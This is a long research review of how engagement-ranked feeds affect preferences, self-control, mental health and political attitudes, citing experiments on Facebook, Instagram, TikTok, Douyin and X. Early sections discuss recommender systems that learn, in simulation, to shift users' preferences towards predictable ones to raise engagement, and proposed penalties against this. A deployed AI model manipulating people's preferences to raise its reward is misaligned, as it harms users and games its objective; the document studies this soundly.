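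In an earlier version of its system, Pinterest added a penalty for pictures that users opened and abandoned within a second. Overall results improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less often, so the company changed the threshold for them. Pinterest could detect this harm because it reduced retention, but by the same measure, a preference shift that made people come back more often would have counted as a success.

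### Is the effect large enough to matter?

The main reason to doubt Russell's account of current feeds is that people are hard to change. A system can usually gain more, and sooner, by choosing items that better fit their present tastes. The two-round example assumes a very large effect, in which one post raises the chance of a later click from 0.5 to 0.7. If the post raised it only to 0.55, the polarizing item would earn 0.95 in total, and even a system that planned ahead would not choose it.

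Small effects can add up over many rounds, but the system has to detect them among everything else that influences a user. Suppose a user clicks on 50 of the 1,000 posts she sees next month, and seeing one polarizing post today would add a tenth of a click on average. If clicks were independent, a test would need about 38,000 users in each group for the effect to reach twice its standard error, and more in practice because people differ. A large platform has enough users for one such comparison. Learning which of millions of posts have this effect on which kinds of people is much harder, though a model could do it with less data if similar posts had similar effects.

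Real platforms provide some indirect evidence. The celebrity sleep campaign in China had lasting effects on behaviour, but the researchers attributed them to the recommender having identified tastes people already had. A 2023 experiment on X tested whether its feed changes political attitudes, but a feed can change attitudes without getting more clicks as a result, and without having learned to change them.

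The researchers who take the incentive most seriously don't claim to have found real recommenders acting on it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wrote that nobody had yet measured how far manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Two years later, the paper on influenceable rewards still listed as an open question whether real recommenders that use reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies. The results from Pinterest and Kuaishou show that such systems can increase retention, but not whether they do it by changing what people want.

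A direct test would adapt Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. A company could train one ranker on users who stay with that ranker and another on users whom the company keeps switching between systems, then compare what the two rankers recommend. It would also have to measure users' preferences before and after the test, using something other than clicks.

Feeds can also exploit people without changing them. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a recommender that chose the video each user was most likely to finish, once a day. That likelihood depended partly on the user's preferences and partly on their susceptibility to tricks such as cliffhangers, both of which stayed fixed. When the recommender had full information about both, users finished 77 percent of its videos but ended up worse off than if they had done something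 else. When a recommender instead chose the video each user would like best, they finished only 46 percent but were better off.

### Penalizing preference shifts

The 2022 paper also proposes a safeguard. Before deploying a new recommender, a company would use records of past recommendations and choices to train a model of how users' preferences change. The company would then simulate how the new recommender would affect those preferences, and penalize the recommender for shifts outside a set that the company considers safe.

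Carroll and colleagues use the user's initial preferences and what they call "natural" shifts as two rough standards of safety. Natural shifts are the changes that would occur if the feed chose items at random. Their penalized system maximizes the sum of three scores, which measure how much the user would value the items she chose under her current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed with a random feed.

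They tested the idea on simulated users, in an environment they had built so that some preferences made users' choices more predictable. The table shows average total scores.

| System | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
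| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the planning system achieved the highest engagement by moving users towards the predictable preferences. By the standard of their initial preferences, the items users ended up choosing were worth about nothing. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the planning system kept users much closer to both standards.

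Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. The paper calls this loss slight, but companies celebrate gains of a fraction of one percent. A system can also be expected to do well on scores it was trained to maximize. Better scores are evidence that the training worked, but not that the two standards capture what is good for people.

In practice, a company would have to estimate its users' preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated the systems with their estimated model, the penalized system still ranked above the unpenalized one, but the model put the unpenalized system's total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company that relied on the model would have chosen the right system but underestimated how far the other one moved its users.

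### Judging a feed by preferences it helped to form

Suppose the woman with the video app comes to love watching chefs quarrel. If the company asks her, she says truthfully that her feed is excellent. A year earlier, she would have been dismayed to learn that she would spend her evenings this way. Surveys can correct for impulsive clicks, but a survey today cannot show whether to trust her present answer or the one she would have given a year ago.

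The 2024 paper on influenceable rewards illustrates the difficulty with two invented users. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but if it does, she will be glad and want it to continue. Most people would object to what happens to Bob, and many would approve of what happens to Diana. Yet the two cases have the same mathematical structure, with the same rewards for the same sequence of actions, so a formula based only on those rewards can't distinguish between them.

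The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a weakness in each.

| Whose preferences count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she ends up with | Ignores what she wanted before the system influenced her |
| Those she started with | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
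| Hers at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | May permit almost nothing |
| Hers at the next response only | Still allows clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which set that is |
| All those she might come to have, each of which must favour acting over doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The final objective in the table is the most cautious. It would protect Bob, but it would also leave Diana on the sofa, because she wants the trainer to leave her alone while she is tired. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) explores the related aim of keeping preferences stationary. That would rule out manipulation, but it would also prevent a feed from helping anyone acquire a taste for opera.

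Another possibility is to ask people which preferences they would like to have. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film and wishes she didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that gradually changed his mind would help him. They criticize the penalty on unnatural shifts because it would penalize this change even though he welcomes it. People also care how their preferences change, and may accept a change that comes from their own reading but resent the same change if a company engineered it.

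Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing content likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. It could also show people what it has inferred about them. A user who learned that her profile included a love of 1970s musicals could confirm it or have the system treat it as an anomaly.

Consent of this kind requires the company to know what change an item is likely to cause. So far, researchers have predicted such changes only for simulated users. Ashton and Franklin also recognize that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy them. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch, but probably not their wish to be healthy. They write that no one knows how easily years of daily recommendations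 could change such a wish.

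## Effects on attention, time use and self-control

A feed can harm people even if it doesn't change their preferences. Suppose the woman with the video app spends an extra hour on it tonight. She may regret the hour, find it harder to concentrate tomorrow, or be less happy next month, and any of these can happen without the others. In the news-article experiment described earlier, people more enjoyed the articles that matched their impulses, but thought their time was less well spent.

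The ranking might keep a user watching, but so might autoplay, knowing that her friends are on the app, or having a phone within reach at midnight. An experiment measures only the effect of what it changes. Most of the large experiments removed an app or limited the time people spent on it, so their results combine the effect of the ranking with the effects of everything else about the app. A few smaller experiments changed the ranking and left the app in place.

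### Use that people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides one of the most careful estimates of unwanted use. It defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases demand tomorrow, and self-control problems, which lead people to use more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit alone need not be harmful, since exercise can also become a habit.

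In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced this use over three weeks. The group cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which is evidence of habit.

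To measure self-control, the researchers gave a separately randomized group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most users could not override it immediately. Someone with perfect self-control would have little use for such a tool, but 78 percent of the group set limits that constrained them and kept doing so until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

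The researchers then estimated how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems at all. They assumed that the limits had removed those problems completely, which makes the estimate conservative. That gives a direct effect of 22 minutes. But lower use also weakens the habit, which lowers use further. In a simplified version of the calculation, each minute of lasting reduction lowers demand by another h minutes, so the total reduction R is

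R = 22 + h × R, or R = 22/(1 − h)

If h is 0.54, a value chosen to reproduce the published result, R is about 48 minutes. The full model, fitted to both treatments, gives 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of all use.

More than half of that figure therefore depends on how the model treats habit. The participants were also volunteers, and the surveys helped them set limits that matched their ideal, which probably made the tool more effective. But the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population.

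Unwanted use varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They also note that short video has grown enormously since 2020, so the figures may be out of date.

Participants foresaw their own behaviour fairly well, with the control group underestimating its future use by about 4 percent. This foresight matters because, in the model of the impulsive and reflective user, a company's dependence on its users protects them only if they foresee their impulses. But participants paid less attention to habit. When they learned three weeks ahead that they would be paid to cut down, they reduced their use in advance by only 12 percent of the amount the model predicts for someone who takes habit fully into account.

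### What the ranking adds

The 31 percent includes the effect of everything that makes six apps hard to stop using, and one of the six is a web browser, which has no feed of its own to rank. Estimating how much of the 31 percent is due to the recommender requires an experiment that changes the recommender.

*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users for a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalized one. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and reported more self-control, but they enjoyed it less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so some of the change may have come from two weeks of answering daily questions about TikTok.

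*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger study, a two-week field experiment with 612 people in the European Union. Turning off personalization significantly reduced problematic use of TikTok but had no measurable effect on mental health. Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, described in the next section, also found that people engaged less when they had a chronological feed.

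*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. For four weeks, researchers paid some participants to turn off personalization and others to stop using Douyin. Afterwards, those who had turned off personalization used Douyin less than the control group and had a lower opinion of it, while those who had quit showed no significant change in use. Perhaps people who spent a month with a duller feed learned that they could do without Douyin, while those who quit still remembered the better feed. However, the American payments did have a lasting effect, so time away can sometimes weaken the habit too.

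Recommendations do not always increase viewing time. *SwitchTube* (2026) tested three versions of a video app: one with recommendations, one without, and one that let people switch between the two. Median time was highest in the version without recommendations, which surprised the designers. With recommendations, people started more videos but spent less time on each. Someone who has searched for an hour-long lecture may well watch for longer, and with less regret, than someone who is browsing.

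Some of the regret also comes from design features other than the order of posts. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, altered the TikTok feed so that users had to start each video themselves. People felt more in control and were less likely to lose track of time. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, compared ways of interrupting 104 people as they scrolled through short videos. For highly impulsive participants, a plain pop-up worked better than visual effects or vibrations that gradually intensified. An app could adopt either design without changing its ranking score.

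### Why some users would pay for everyone to leave

People can overuse an app and still be glad to have it. Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, but they also cite estimates that put the benefits of a single platform between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. Economists usually estimate these benefits by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it.

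Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this method makes the wrong comparison. It compares using the platform with being left out of it, but measuring the benefit of the platform's existence requires a comparison with a world in which nobody has it. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about both comparisons.

Each student stated the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate an account for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and the student would receive it only if it met the stated minimum. Students had reason to answer honestly, because overstating the minimum could mean missing an offer worth taking and understating it could mean being held to one that was too low. The researchers then repeated the exercise for a deactivation that would include all participating students at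 the university.

| Four-week proposal | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Leave while others stay | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leave when the other participants have been asked to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Have all participants leave, including oneself | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

If a campus without TikTok is worth zero to the average user, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would need $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, so being the only one without it must be worth −$79. Using TikTok is the better of the two options she controls, and the usual method counts the $55 difference between them as her benefit. This calculation is approximate because the collective proposal would have removed only the participating students from TikTok, not the whole campus.

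When the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, students placed a large positive value on keeping them, which suggests that the earlier result doesn't simply reflect a liking for the idea of everyone putting their phones down. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment in which people valued alternative social apps much more if all users had to leave TikTok than if only they did, as expected if much of an app's value depends on who else uses it.

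Still, the size of the trap is uncertain. Sixty percent of TikTok users were willing to pay for a collective deactivation, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without the app (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). Among Instagram users, 46 percent were willing to pay and 57 percent preferred a world without it. A month's break for the whole campus may appeal to people who would not want to abolish the app. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study. Students also doubted that the collective deactivation would happen, with the Instagram group putting the chance at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so this doubt probably made the trap look smaller than it is.

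A company can keep users who would be better off if its product didn't exist, as long as each of them would be worse off leaving on their own. This can happen without weak self-control or engagement ranking. Asked why they stayed, 76 percent of Instagram users and 40 percent of TikTok users mainly cited fear of missing out, which a chronological Instagram could also cause. This kind of trap still weakens the argument that a platform's dependence on its users protects them.

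### Deactivation and mood

People are slightly happier when they stop using a social media app, as one might expect if they overuse it or feel trapped on it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials, which included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. Academics and Meta researchers collaborated on the study, and the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. About a quarter of the users received $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week.

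Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Those who had left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of the three, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

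In the trials, people who left Facebook freed up 37 minutes a day, but their total app use fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram freed up 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps. The trials therefore largely compared Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps, several of which also rank by engagement. The measured difference in mood would be small whether all these apps did little harm or all did similar harm. Participants also left individually, so they missed out on what others were still doing there. Leaving together might improve their mood more.

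Smaller trials tend to find larger effects. *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause...* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 experiments in which cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Together, the experiments had 5,544 participants, less than a third as many as the Facebook trial. Small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, which may inflate the average. Participants who know they have cut down may also report the benefits they expect. The large trials reduced this problem by having the control group give up the platform for a week as well.

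Other meta-analyses found no clear effect from taking a break from social media. The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 studies and found an average improvement of 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* reports on another, which found no significant change in positive emotions, negative emotions or life satisfaction. Haidt and Rausch reply that Ferguson mixed very different experiments. When other researchers reanalysed his data, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (−0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (0.156), which would fit if quitting causes withdrawal at first. This explanation is plausible, though people who quit Douyin for four weeks had worse mental health at the end than the control group.

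Meta also ran its own trial in 2020. According to an internal summary that Haidt and Rausch quote, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative". That objection has some merit, since participants may have read that Facebook was bad for them, but Meta could have designed a further trial to test it.

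Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned two-week trial with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries.

### Short video and the ability to concentrate

Research on attention is more recent and relies mainly on correlations. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), a meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. Heavier use of short video was associated with poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and, less strongly, with poorer mental health (−0.21). Differences in use statistically account for about 14 percent of the differences in attention. The meta-analysis found no significant link with body image or self-esteem. As esanum's *TikTok and Co* points out, many of the studies measured viewing and attention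 at the same time, so they can't show which came first. People who already have trouble concentrating may prefer short videos.

An experiment by Castelo and colleagues (2025), quoted in Smith's *Are you finally ready to admit it's the phones?* (2026), gives better evidence of cause, though it studied phones rather than feeds. For two weeks, an app blocked all mobile internet access on participants' phones, but they could still call, text and use the internet on their computers. Their sustained attention, measured by an objective test, improved, as did their mental health and well-being. The researchers report that 91 percent of participants improved on at least one of these outcomes, but 87.5 percent would do so by chance if each score were as likely to rise as to fall, independently of the others.

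In the Douyin experiment, which tested the recommender itself, people who turned off personalization reported working or studying more efficiently. Cognitive ability did not change, either for them or for people who stopped using Douyin. The American payments for using social media less raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because participants said they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

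These results suggest that feeds interrupt concentration more than they damage the capacity for it. A student who checks her phone every ten minutes gets less done, but may do as well as ever on a test taken with the phone in another room. Castelo's result fits this explanation less well, because his participants did improve when their attention was tested. But they also spent more time exercising, socializing in person and being in nature, any of which might have improved their attention.

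### The dispute over adolescents

Few of these trials say anything about people under 18. For adolescents, researchers depend more on surveys and on comparisons between places, and they disagree sharply about how to read them. (Courts are now hearing related arguments about addictive design.)

Haidt and Rausch, who say they are making the case for the prosecution, argue that social media harms adolescents on a very large scale. They cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. They also stress direct harms, which hardly anyone disputes. In one of Instagram's internal surveys, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week.

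Critics reply that the overall association between social media and well-being is tiny. A 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01. Haidt and Rausch object that this average mixes anxiety and depression with outcomes such as social connection, which social media may improve. Taken separately, the correlations in the same meta-analysis were 0.18 for anxiety and 0.13 for depression. Separating the outcomes makes sense, because improving someone's friendships doesn't necessarily relieve their depression. But a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in depression, and some of that may come from depressed teenagers using social media more.

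The psychologist Candice Odgers thinks this reverse path explains the associations researchers find over time. Haidt and Rausch deny that the studies she cites support her, and point to recent work in which heavier use predicted later depression. They acknowledge that some studies find effects in both directions.

Researchers also disagree about subgroups. Haidt and Rausch focus on girls and heavy users, for whom the associations are strongest. If researchers choose a subgroup after seeing the results, they are likely to exaggerate the effect. The Instagram deactivation trial offers some support for concern about young women. Those aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

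Even if social media harms adolescents, ranking may not be the reason. Haidt and Rausch polled Americans aged 18 to 27 and found that 47 percent wished TikTok had never been invented, but only 15 percent said the same of YouTube, which has spent many years refining its recommender. They also cite evidence that symptoms of mental illness increased at American colleges soon after Facebook arrived between 2004 and 2006. The deactivation paper points out that Facebook had no news feed during that rollout, so engagement ranking cannot explain the increase. Other studies they cite found worse mental health after the arrival of high-speed internet, which gave people access to much more than feeds.

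Ranking could still seriously harm a minority of users without this showing in averages. Lerman cites evidence that short-video recommenders show more material about extreme dieting to users at risk of eating disorders. She suggests that images of ideal bodies provoke envy and comparison, which lead to engagement and so to more such images. Seeing more of this material does not establish that it makes these users ill, and Lerman says the causal effects of social media on mental health are still debated.

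## Effects on political attitudes and polarization

A feed might affect at least four aspects of a person's politics, and researchers have found different effects on each. These are her exposure (which political posts she sees), her opinions on policy (such as how urgent she thinks immigration is), her partisanship (the party she identifies with), and her affective polarization (the gap between her warmth towards her own political side and towards the other). Surveys often measure warmth with a "feeling thermometer", which asks people to rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). If the woman with the video app began to see twice as many posts about immigration, she might worry about it more but still support the same party and like its opponents as much as before.

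### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, in the same collaboration between Meta and outside academics that produced the deactivation trials. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing the algorithm from people's feeds while they kept using the app. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of consenting users had a chronological feed, and a control group kept the normal algorithmic one.

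Switching to a chronological feed changed what people saw considerably. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that Facebook's chronological feed contained over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but only about half as much uncivil content. People with chronological feeds also liked, shared and commented less, and moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. Yet after three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation.

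A related trial removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and there was some sign that they knew less about current events. Again, their polarization did not measurably change.

### The dispute over the null results

Meta changed the control group's feed while the trial was running. Around the election, it made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate data from Meta to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after the election.

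In the trial, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had reduced the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent throughout, the normal algorithm's share would have been 78 percent of the chronological feed's (0.591/0.76), a gap of 22 percent instead of 41. This estimate is rough because the drop began on 3 November, overlapping with little more than half of the trial, and because Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently. A surge of election misinformation may also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

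The criticism is strongest for the finding about exposure, because the trial made Facebook's usual algorithm look better at limiting misinformation than it probably was. It is less clear how much the criticism affects the findings on attitudes. A milder control feed might have hidden some benefit of switching to a chronological one, but Bagchi and colleagues had no data on attitudes to test this.

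Other critics object to the collaboration itself. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that when academics depend on a platform's own data and classifiers, other researchers cannot properly check or repeat the work. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had shaped the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, Meta has cited the research as evidence that its platforms have less influence on politics than many people assume. The trial cannot support so broad a claim because it compared two ways of ordering posts on Facebook, not countries with and without Facebook. As Iyer notes, people with chronological feeds still saw what their friends had found and shared through algorithmic ones.

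### Filter bubbles

Many accounts of how feeds polarize people rely on the filter bubble, in which a system that predicts engagement shows people more of what they already agree with until their views harden. In a "rabbit hole", the content also becomes more extreme over time.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that the median American Facebook user received 50.4 percent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 percent from those with the opposite leaning. But only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

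Ranking did little to create this imbalance directly. In the chronological-feed trial, like-minded sources supplied 53.7 percent of the algorithmic feed and 48.1 percent of the chronological one, while opposing sources supplied 20.7 and 18.7 percent. Both feeds therefore had about 2.6 like-minded posts for each opposing one. The algorithmic feed had more from both kinds of source and less from sources without a clear leaning. The imbalance must come mostly from the friends, pages and groups people are connected to, though past recommendations may have influenced those connections.

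In an experiment with 23,377 people, Nyhan and colleagues moved like-minded sources down in the feeds of a randomly chosen group for three months around the 2020 election. These sources' share of what the group saw fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent, and the group saw slightly less uncivil content. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed significantly, including affective polarization, for which the experiment could have detected an effect as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. The treated group was more likely than the control group to engage with the like-minded posts it did see.

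The treatment was weaker than it sounds, because most of what people see on Facebook isn't political. The average person saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If 7 percent of those were political, roughly the share on Facebook as a whole, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that adding like-minded content might do more harm than removing it does good, but they did not test this for ethical reasons.

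On YouTube, the concern is more often about rabbit holes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of the site. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, one version of the site recommended three videos from the same side and one from the other, while another version recommended two from each side. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no substantial effect on their attitudes. However, each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and people who have spent years watching such videos may react differently.

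TikTok's feed depends less on whom people follow, so its recommendations reflect the algorithm more directly. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 tests with automated accounts that first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party. These accounts then received more content from that party's side than untrained accounts did, which fits the idea of a filter bubble. But anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2 percent of partisan recommendations to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up only 5.8 percent of those to Republican accounts. Popularity, measured by likes, views and similar figures, did not explain the difference. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations. Because automated accounts have no attitudes to change, the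 audit provides evidence only about exposure.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Nearly everyone in the Meta trials had used an algorithmic feed for years, so those trials could test only what happens when people lose it. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so outside researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on or off without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. They paid participants a few dollars to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

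Before the experiment, 24 percent of participants used the chronological feed and 76 percent used the algorithmic one. The table shows each group's answers at the end, in percent.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Algorithm turned on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
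| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Turning the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Turning the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. This half of the experiment had about three times as many people, so a reversal as large as 0.12 would almost certainly have been visible. Partisanship and affective polarization did not change in either half, with estimates within 0.01 of zero.

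After seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. This is consistent with the algorithm having influenced the long-standing users before the experiment began. But those users had chosen the algorithmic feed themselves and may already have differed from the others, so the comparison is only suggestive.

To measure exposure, Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. News organizations supplied 26.7 percent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3 percent in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5 percent in the chronological feed to 27.3 percent in the algorithmic one. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 percent, and the share of liberal posts from 32.0 to 33.0 percent.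 Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the algorithmic feed, partly because the sample included more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

The shift in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in this group's feeds only from 52.4 to 54.2 percent, which seems a small change to produce the shift. Perhaps it mattered more that activists had replaced news organizations, but the experiment did not vary the two changes separately.

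The results apply to one platform in one summer, under Elon Musk, who endorsed Trump a year later. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company.

### Why turning the algorithm off may not undo its effects

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. Suppose a man with a chronological feed follows a newspaper and a football club. He turns the algorithm on, and it shows him posts by a conservative activist he has never heard of. He likes them and follows her. If he later turns the algorithm off, her posts will still appear, because he now follows her.

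The data fit this explanation. People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. If they had switched to a chronological feed at the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never turned the algorithm on. There was no such difference before the experiment. People who turned the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

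The evidence on which accounts people followed is thinner than the evidence on their opinions, because fewer than half of the participants shared their account names. The share following a conservative account rose from 8.0 to 11.7 percent, which amounts to about ten people in a group of fewer than 300. This 3.7-point increase is smaller than the 7.4-point increase in the share with a negative view of Zelensky. New follows are therefore unlikely to explain the whole change in opinion while the algorithm was on, and the algorithmic feed could also have persuaded people who followed nobody new.

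The asymmetry has other possible explanations. People persuaded by a post may stay persuaded after such posts disappear. Users who had chosen a chronological feed may also have reacted differently to the algorithm. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but these users may also have had a stronger wish for control, which nobody measured. A more direct test would turn the algorithm on for new users and then off again, and track both their opinions and the accounts they follow.

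A conservative shift is not in itself a misalignment with users' interests, and some users may welcome it. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right, a user who dislikes the algorithm's effect cannot undo it just by turning the algorithm off, which is one of the simplest corrections available. She would also have to work out which accounts she had followed because of the algorithm.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

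*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that left X's algorithm on and changed only how much hostile political content people saw. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

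The experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one random group and added some to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group.

| Outcome, compared with control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
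|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the trial | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on warmth were similar for both parties. Stanford University (2025) emphasizes that the tool did not remove political posts and did not need X's cooperation. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

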